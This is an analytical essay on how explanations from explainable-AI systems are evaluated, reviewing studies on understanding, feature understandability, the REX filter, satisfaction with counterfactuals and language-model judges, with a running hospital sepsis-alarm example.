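*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to answer the objection that explanations aim at understanding and only the nurse can know whether she understands. It divides understanding into comprehension, which is knowing that something is the case, and "enabledness", which is knowing how to do something. Each can be shallow or deep. The paper's example is a short program that prints a song counting down from 99 bottles. Someone with shallow enabledness can make the song start at 77. Someone with deep comprehension may notice that the program will print "1 bottles", and with deep enabledness they can fix it.

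An evaluator can test all of these abilities, and a learner's feeling of understanding cannot replace such a test because the learner may be wrong. Buschmeier and colleagues acknowledge that explanations may leave people with a false impression of understanding, as the experiments with placebic explanations also suggest. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, conclude from Langer's 1978 study of such explanations that evaluation has to go beyond whether people accept an explanation.

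If understanding is tied to ability, an explanation need not be exact in every detail. Buschmeier and colleagues cite the philosopher Andrés Páez for the claim that understanding is not always factual. LIME's linear model, for instance, is usually false of a deep network as a whole, but a nurse could use it to predict how the alarm responds to small changes in one patient's record. This would justify accepting an approximation for questions about that patient, but not accepting explanation A, which led to wrong predictions about a single patient in the simulation task.

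### What follows for metrics in explainable AI

*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* applies a pragmatic view to metrics. Schuff and colleagues argue that an explanation is always given *to someone*, so an evaluation is valid only for a particular group of receivers. A perfect explanation in Spanish is useless to someone who speaks only English, and a heatmap over a text may suit a developer but not an end user. Schuff and colleagues still think quality can be assessed objectively within a suitable group, because similar people respond to an explanation in similar ways.

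Their argument supports reporting who the receivers were and what they wanted to do, and it counts against averaging scores across groups with different needs. If the hospital tested its explanations on five nurses and five doctors facing the decisions in the table above, the lactate and ward-code explanations would each have an average goodness of 0.5, which would hide that each is useless to half the staff.

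The argument doesn't imply that an explanation is true because its receivers agree about it. If every nurse on the ward believes that fever drives the alarm, they will agree about explanation A and all be wrong. Schuff and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming the explanation is faithful and discussing only the qualities people can perceive. They also distinguish perceived from actual helpfulness, citing a study in which people preferred the decision-support system they performed worse with.

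That distinction matters for their own case study of question-answering systems, in which they found that automatic scores, such as overlap with human-annotated facts, correlated poorly with people's quality ratings. This is good evidence that the scores do not measure perceived quality, but weaker evidence that they do not measure actual helpfulness, because the ratings can also fail to measure it.

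Gilpin and colleagues argue that the quality of an explanation depends partly on its purpose. Their example is a self-driving car that hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian. A developer wants to know how the car interpreted its inputs, the passenger wants to know that it was trying to save a life, and a court wants to know who is responsible for the damage. An explanation that serves one of these purposes may be useless for the others. They also warn that people can trust a system that isn't trustworthy, so increased trust doesn't show that an explanation has done its job. On their view, an evaluator can check whether an explanation meets the requirements of its purpose without asking whether the passenger felt reassured.

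Pragmatic theories are compatible with an expert writing down what an explanation would have to tell the nurse, if the expert first finds out what she has to decide and what she already knows. They do count against using the sepsis specialist's list for every receiver, since it answers a question about sepsis that the nurse may not be asking. The nurse could correct the expert's account of her work, but a test on the model would still be needed to establish whether the explanation is true.

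## Metrics that use both expert and receiver input

Besides having the sepsis nurse correct an expert's account of her work, the hospital could ask her which inputs she understands before it trains a model. It could use her past ratings to predict which explanations she would reject, or have a language model answer in her place. It could also test an explanation's content on the model and ask her only to work with different presentations of that content.

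### Asking receivers before training the model

An explanation that attributes a rejected loan to a low "character" score doesn't help an applicant who doesn't know what "character" measures. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) therefore use their Feature Understandability Scale to ask people how well they understand each input. People rate the input from 1 to 5 on eight or nine statements, and its score is the average rating.

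For numerical inputs, five of the eight statements are about the input itself, such as whether the rater knows what it measures and can tell a high value from a low one. The other three cover whether the input is important for the outcome, whether it should help predict the outcome, and whether its influence is fair. The score therefore combines the rater's understanding of the input with a judgement, like the sepsis specialist's list, about what the model ought to use.

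Suppose the nurse knows what the ward code means but thinks it shouldn't be used in a diagnosis. If she gives the code 5 on the first five statements and 1 on the other three, it scores 28/8 = 3.5. If she gives lactate 3 on the first five and 5 on the other three, it scores 30/8 = 3.75, so lactate ranks higher even though she understands it less.

The scores enter after an ordinary selection of inputs. In this pilot study, an algorithm picked the ten inputs that best predicted the outcome, and the researchers kept the five most understandable of these. A comparison model used the five best predictors. One dataset was about customers leaving a phone company, and the other was about identifying smokers from physical measurements. The follow-up, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*,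 used the same data with new raters and shortlists of nine and eight inputs. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on each class:

| Study | Data | Model | Five best predictors | Five understandable inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Phone customers | Decision tree | 74.56% | 73.08% |
| Pilot | Phone customers | Random forest | 75.05% | 75.26% |
| Pilot | Smoking | Decision tree | 76.05% | 75.57% |
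| Pilot | Smoking | Random forest | 75.70% | 75.49% |
| Follow-up | Phone customers | Random forest | 75.35% | 75.25% |
| Follow-up | Smoking | Random forest | 75.40% | 75.54% |

Choosing understandable inputs never lowered a model's score by more than 1.5 percentage points. But every model in the table has only five inputs, because the researchers wanted short explanations. In the follow-up, a random forest with all 24 smoking inputs and almost no tuning averaged 83.1%. The limit of five inputs therefore lowered the score on the smoking data by about 7.5 points, while choosing understandable inputs did not reduce it at all. On the phone data, the model with all 19 inputs averaged only 73.3%, so the limit caused no similar drop.

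In the follow-up's smoking model, age and weight replaced two blood measurements, GTP and serum creatinine. To test whether such changes improved the explanations, Rossberg and colleagues showed 60 people pairs of explanations for the same case and asked which they understood better. Participants chose the new version in 185 of 300 comparisons for phone customers and 200 of 300 for smoking, both significantly more often than chance. Another 59 people rated explanations one at a time on a scale from 10 to 50. The new versions scored 1.03 points higher for phone customers and 0.08 points higher for smoking, but neither difference was significant.

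The results are compatible because a direct comparison can reveal small differences that separate ratings miss. However, they show a preference rather than better understanding, because the raters did not have to use the explanations. The raters were also not the intended receivers. The pilot accepted any adult with adequate English, and the follow-up recruited online participants from three countries.

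An explanation can also be wrong about an input that the reader understands. One of the pilot's example explanations describes monthly charges of 165.83 as below average, while one in the follow-up describes charges of 96.05 as above average. Both are about the same phone company's customers, so at least one must be wrong.

The method's advantage over overlap scores is that it changes the model as well as the explanation. If the nurses' ratings removed the ward code from the sepsis model's inputs, the new model could not use the code directly. It could still infer the ward from the time of a blood test if each ward draws blood at a fixed hour. The method can also discard a valuable input just because few people have heard of it. Limiting the choice to a shortlist of good predictors reduces the loss of accuracy, but a scientist looking for unfamiliar signals would still miss them.

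### Learning which explanations people would reject

Receivers can also rate a sample of finished explanations, and their ratings can train a program to score the rest. REX, which Stradiotti and colleagues built to detect both machine-side and human-side failures, uses such a program to give each explanation a quality score. If the score falls below a threshold, REX withholds both the prediction and the explanation, and a person decides without them.

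To train REX, the researchers label a set of explanations as good or bad. A simple classifier then learns to predict the label from the attributions and from measures of their faithfulness and their stability when the explanation method runs again. Raters can also flag individual attributions as wrong. The researchers use these flags to make extra training examples by slightly changing attributions that should not affect the label.

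In tests on five datasets, an explanation counted as good only if it was faithful, stable and plausible. The least faithful 10% of explanations counted as unfaithful, and the least stable 10% as unstable. These cut-offs are relative, so if an explanation method misdescribed the model in half of all cases, most of those explanations would still count as faithful.

The researchers simulated human judgments of plausibility in these tests, using lists of relevant and irrelevant features. They based the lists on clinical guidelines for two medical datasets and on concerns about fairness or spurious correlations for the other three. For COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending, the irrelevant features were sex and race, and an explanation counted as plausible only if it gave both an attribution of zero.

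REX had an AUROC of 0.99 on COMPAS. AUROC is the probability that a program ranks a randomly chosen good explanation above a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This task was easy because REX receives the attributions for sex and race and only has to learn to check whether they are zero. On the breast cancer data, where the list of features was longer, its AUROC was 0.67.

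The COMPAS rule has the same weakness as the sepsis specialist's list. If a model uses race, a faithful explanation has to mention it, and the rule then labels that explanation bad. But withholding the model's prediction may well be right in that case.

In a test with real people, Stradiotti and colleagues used a model that estimates the chance that a football shot will become a goal. They recruited 175 people who watch and play football, so the people receiving the explanations also knew the subject. Each of 1,050 explanations was rated by five people, who saw the players' positions, the predicted chance of a goal, and arrows showing the influence of features such as distance to the goal. The researchers then removed unreliable raters and explanations whose ratings differed widely, which left 718 explanations.

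REX's AUROC on these was 0.64, compared with 0.53 for the best competitor, an adapted version of a metric that learns from human ratings. Methods that reject a prediction because the model is unsure of it, or because the case is unusual, did no better than chance. REX therefore learned something about the raters' judgements that a model's confidence does not reveal, but it would still rank more than a third of such pairs wrongly. The study left out disputed explanations, on which REX could perform worse.

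REX inherits the raters' errors because they were asked how closely the explanation matched how they would explain the prediction themselves. Suppose the football model has wrongly learned that a nearby defender makes a goal more likely. Raters object to a faithful explanation that shows this, so REX learns to reject it, while an unfaithful explanation that hides the mistake gets a good label. REX also receives a measure of faithfulness, but in the football study, training gives that measure weight only if it correlates with what the raters like. The labels in the other tests avoid part of this problem by requiring faithfulness separately.

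### Predicting satisfaction from other ratings

*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025) examines what makes people satisfied with counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would change the output. In one example, a 31-year-old woman would have to raise her education from high school to a bachelor's degree to earn above average.

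In an earlier survey, 206 people rated 30 such explanations for overall satisfaction and seven other qualities. The researchers excluded ten people and fitted a linear model to the remaining 5,880 sets of ratings. The model explained about 76% of the variation in satisfaction. The two strongest predictors were feasibility (whether someone could realistically make the change) and trust (the belief that the change would bring about the outcome). A one-point increase in either was associated with about 0.36 points more satisfaction. Completeness came next, at 0.17 points, while fairness added almost nothing once the model included the other ratings.

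These figures overstate how well anyone can predict satisfaction with a new explanation, because the predictors are the same people's ratings of the same explanations. A hospital would have to ask its nurses for seven ratings to predict an eighth, when it could ask for the eighth directly. The ratings also overlap heavily. In a factor analysis, a single factor accounted for 40.5% of the variation in the seven qualities, so people may have based several ratings on one general impression. The analysis is more useful for showing which qualities are associated with satisfaction than for replacing raters.

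The linear model performed almost as well on new explanations, explaining 72% of the variation. For a decision tree, the figure fell from 76% to 55%, probably because the tree had overfit to particular explanations. Neither test used new raters, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to other people. Domnich and colleagues report that medical background (p = .016) and experience with machine learning (p = .030) affected how people rated. However, they tested six background characteristics, and neither result meets the threshold of about .008 that a standard correction for six tests would require.

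Their definition of trust shows how errors get into the prediction. Whether a change would alter the output is a question of fact that an evaluator can settle by running the model, but the raters could only guess. Suppose nurses read two counterfactuals about the sepsis alarm:

| Counterfactual | True of the model? | Feasibility rating | Trust rating | Predicted satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
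| With a typical temperature and heart rate, the alarm would have stayed silent | No | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| On a typical ward, the alarm would have stayed silent | Yes | 2 | 2 | 2.4 |

The last column applies Domnich and colleagues' coefficients, assuming that both counterfactuals get 4 out of 6 on the other qualities and are neither too simple nor too complex. The false one scores more than two points higher because the nurses believe it. A predictor with no error would reproduce their mistake. Domnich and colleagues also cite a study by Zemla and colleagues in which people preferred explanations with several causes, even if the added causes were not factual. A program that maximised predicted satisfaction could therefore learn to add false reasons.

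### Language models as stand-in readers

Language models can rate thousands of explanations. *From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) uses two models, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, to rate 660 written explanations of forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. The models apply four criteria that the researchers set beforehand: how accurately an explanation reports the information supplied to its writer, how well it serves lay readers, how well it serves machine learning experts, and how helpful it is.

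The G-Eval method multiplies each possible score from 1 to 5 by the probability the judge gives it, then adds up the results. For example, if a judge gives a probability of 0.3 to a score of 3 and 0.7 to a score of 4, the explanation gets 3.7.

Lukassen and colleagues varied the forecasting model, the attribution method, the language model that wrote the explanation, and the style of the prompt. For comparison, some writers got no attributions at all, only the forecast, the input values and the forecasting model's past accuracy:

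| Attributions given to the writer | Accuracy | Lay readers | Experts | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.57 | 4.31 | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| SHAP | 4.53 | 4.32 | 3.97 | 4.30 |
| None | 4.49 | 4.31 | 3.78 | 4.38 |

Only the scores for experts differed significantly, and the effect was small. For lay readers, explanations scored as well when the writer had no attributions, and so did not know what the forecast relied on. Lukassen and colleagues point to research in which lay people struggled to interpret attributions, so real readers might also have found no difference. Or the judges may reward any fluent story about cold weeks and heating. High accuracy scores cannot show which possibility is correct, because a writer without attributions cannot misreport them. Asking people to predict the next forecast from each kind of explanation would help to distinguish the two.

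The evidence that the judges match real readers is indirect. Lukassen and colleagues cite a rank correlation of 0.514 between G-Eval and human judgements, where 1 would mean identical rankings. That figure comes from the paper that introduced G-Eval as a method for evaluating generated text in general. The forecast study had no human raters, and its 660 explanations describe only 12 forecasts, from four models in three selected weeks.

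DeepSeek-R1, one of the two judges, also wrote some of the explanations. These got the highest average score, 4.66 against 4.29 for GPT-4o's. The two writers were equal on accuracy, which the judges could check against the supplied information. DeepSeek-R1 scored higher on the other three criteria, including the one about lay readers (4.72 against 4.20). Its explanations may have been better, but language models also tend to give higher scores to text from their own model family. The researchers averaged the two judges' scores, which reduces this bias but does not remove it.

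Stradiotti and colleagues also tried using a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, instead of their lists of features to judge plausibility. REX's AUROC on COMPAS then fell from 0.99 to 0.70. They did not compare Llama's labels with people's, so the drop shows only that the result depends on which rater is used.

For the sepsis alarm, a hospital could have nurses and doctors rate 100 explanations and then check whether a language model's ratings for each role match that group's ratings. The sample should include explanations that the two groups rate differently, because a model that gives the same ratings for both roles could still correlate well with each group where they agree. Even if the model matched both groups closely, its ratings would only be as good as theirs.

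### Testing the content and the presentation separately

Receivers' ratings cause problems in these designs mainly when they are used to judge whether an explanation is true. Sokol and Vogt, in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, avoid this by separating the algorithm that generates the explanation, the text or picture that the receiver gets, and the way the system communicates with the receiver. The algorithm needs mostly technical validation, while user studies are the right way to assess presentation and communication in a particular setting.

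In the sepsis hospital example, the evaluator would first run faithfulness tests, which explanation B passes and explanation A fails. The nurses would then see only versions of B. One might read "lactate, ward code", and another "lactate is high, and this ward had many sepsis cases in the past". If nurses predict the alarm correctly with the second version but not with the first, the problem was the first version's wording.

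The division fails if the presentation changes the content. Suppose the attributions are 0.30 for lactate and 0.25 for ward code, and a designer shows only the largest. The algorithm has passed its test and nurses may find "lactate" very clear, but the display hides nearly half of the reason for the alarm. Converting numbers into text may have caused a similar problem in the contradictory sentences about monthly charges. An evaluator should therefore test both the raw attributions and the finished explanation against the model.

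Some choices affect both the expert and receiver parts of a metric. The pilot by Rossberg and colleagues split each category into separate yes-or-no inputs, which led to phrases such as "their contract category is not Month-to-month". Recombining the categories would make the explanation easier to read, but the researchers note that it would also make it less faithful, since the model used the separate inputs. Tests on the model can measure the loss in faithfulness and tests with receivers can measure the gain in readability, but someone still has to decide whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

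### Weighting criteria by use

Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, propose prioritizing evaluation criteria according to what the explanation is for. They surveyed specialists in explainable AI and, separately, crowd workers about how much different criteria matter in typical uses, such as debugging a model or supporting a decision. The answers supported their view that priorities depend on the use. Both groups therefore help set priorities for a whole class of explanations before anyone scores one.

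Such weights record what people think will matter to them, which may not be what helps them. Combining the weighted criteria into a single score adds a further risk. Suppose explanation A scores 0.3 for faithfulness and 0.9 for clarity, and explanation B scores 1 and 0.4:

| Use | Weight of faithfulness | Weight of clarity | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
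| Answering the alarm | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.72 | 0.58 |

For the nurse, the false explanation scores best because it is clear. Clarity may deserve more weight at the bedside than in debugging, but it also makes a false explanation more harmful. It is safer to require a minimum level of faithfulness and apply the weights only to explanations that reach it. The minimum can depend on the use, since an approximation good enough for one patient's record may be too crude for auditing the whole model.

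T-FIX can also be adapted to its users because its criteria are replaceable. The example explanation scored 0.375, and its claim about the ward code scored 0. Suppose the nurses and the specialist add a criterion that an explanation should report any non-clinical input that influenced the alarm. If the evaluator judges the claim a complete match for this criterion, the claim scores 1 and the total rises to (1 + 0.5 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.625.

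This adds the nurse's needs to an expert's list of criteria. But T-FIX still doesn't check explanations against the model, so an explanation that names a non-clinical input as the cause would earn the same credit even if the model ignores that input. A developer who is allowed to change the criteria after seeing the results could also choose ones that favour their system. Fixing the list before scoring and publishing it with the scores would prevent that.

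### Which standard suits which use

Receivers' approval cannot replace a test on the model in any of these designs, but what the evaluator should add to that test depends on the use. For example, a bank customer who wants to contest a refused loan needs different information from one who wants to know how to get the loan next time. An explanation that names something nobody can change is useless to the customer who plans to reapply. But "the bank would have approved the loan if you were of another race" may be the most valuable explanation for the customer contesting the refusal, even though it would score badly on feasibility, one of the two strongest predictors of satisfaction in the study by Domnich and colleagues.

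The table recommends a standard for each of four uses:

| Use | Standard that fits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | The model's behaviour, with an expert's list to flag surprises | The developer needs to see the features that should not be there, and a metric that rewards expected features would hide them |
| Clinical support | The model's behaviour first, then clinicians' results on their own task, with expert criteria to screen large numbers of explanations | A true explanation can still mislead a nurse who misreads it, and her satisfaction does not show whether she calls the doctor at the right time |
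| Contesting a decision | The model's behaviour when the stated reason changes, then whether the affected person can identify a ground for objection | A false reason sends the objection to the wrong target, and the strongest ground may be something the person cannot change |
| Scientific discovery | The model's behaviour, then independent evidence about the world, with experts judging after they see the explanation | A list written in advance penalises anything new, while a faithful explanation may only reveal a quirk of the data |
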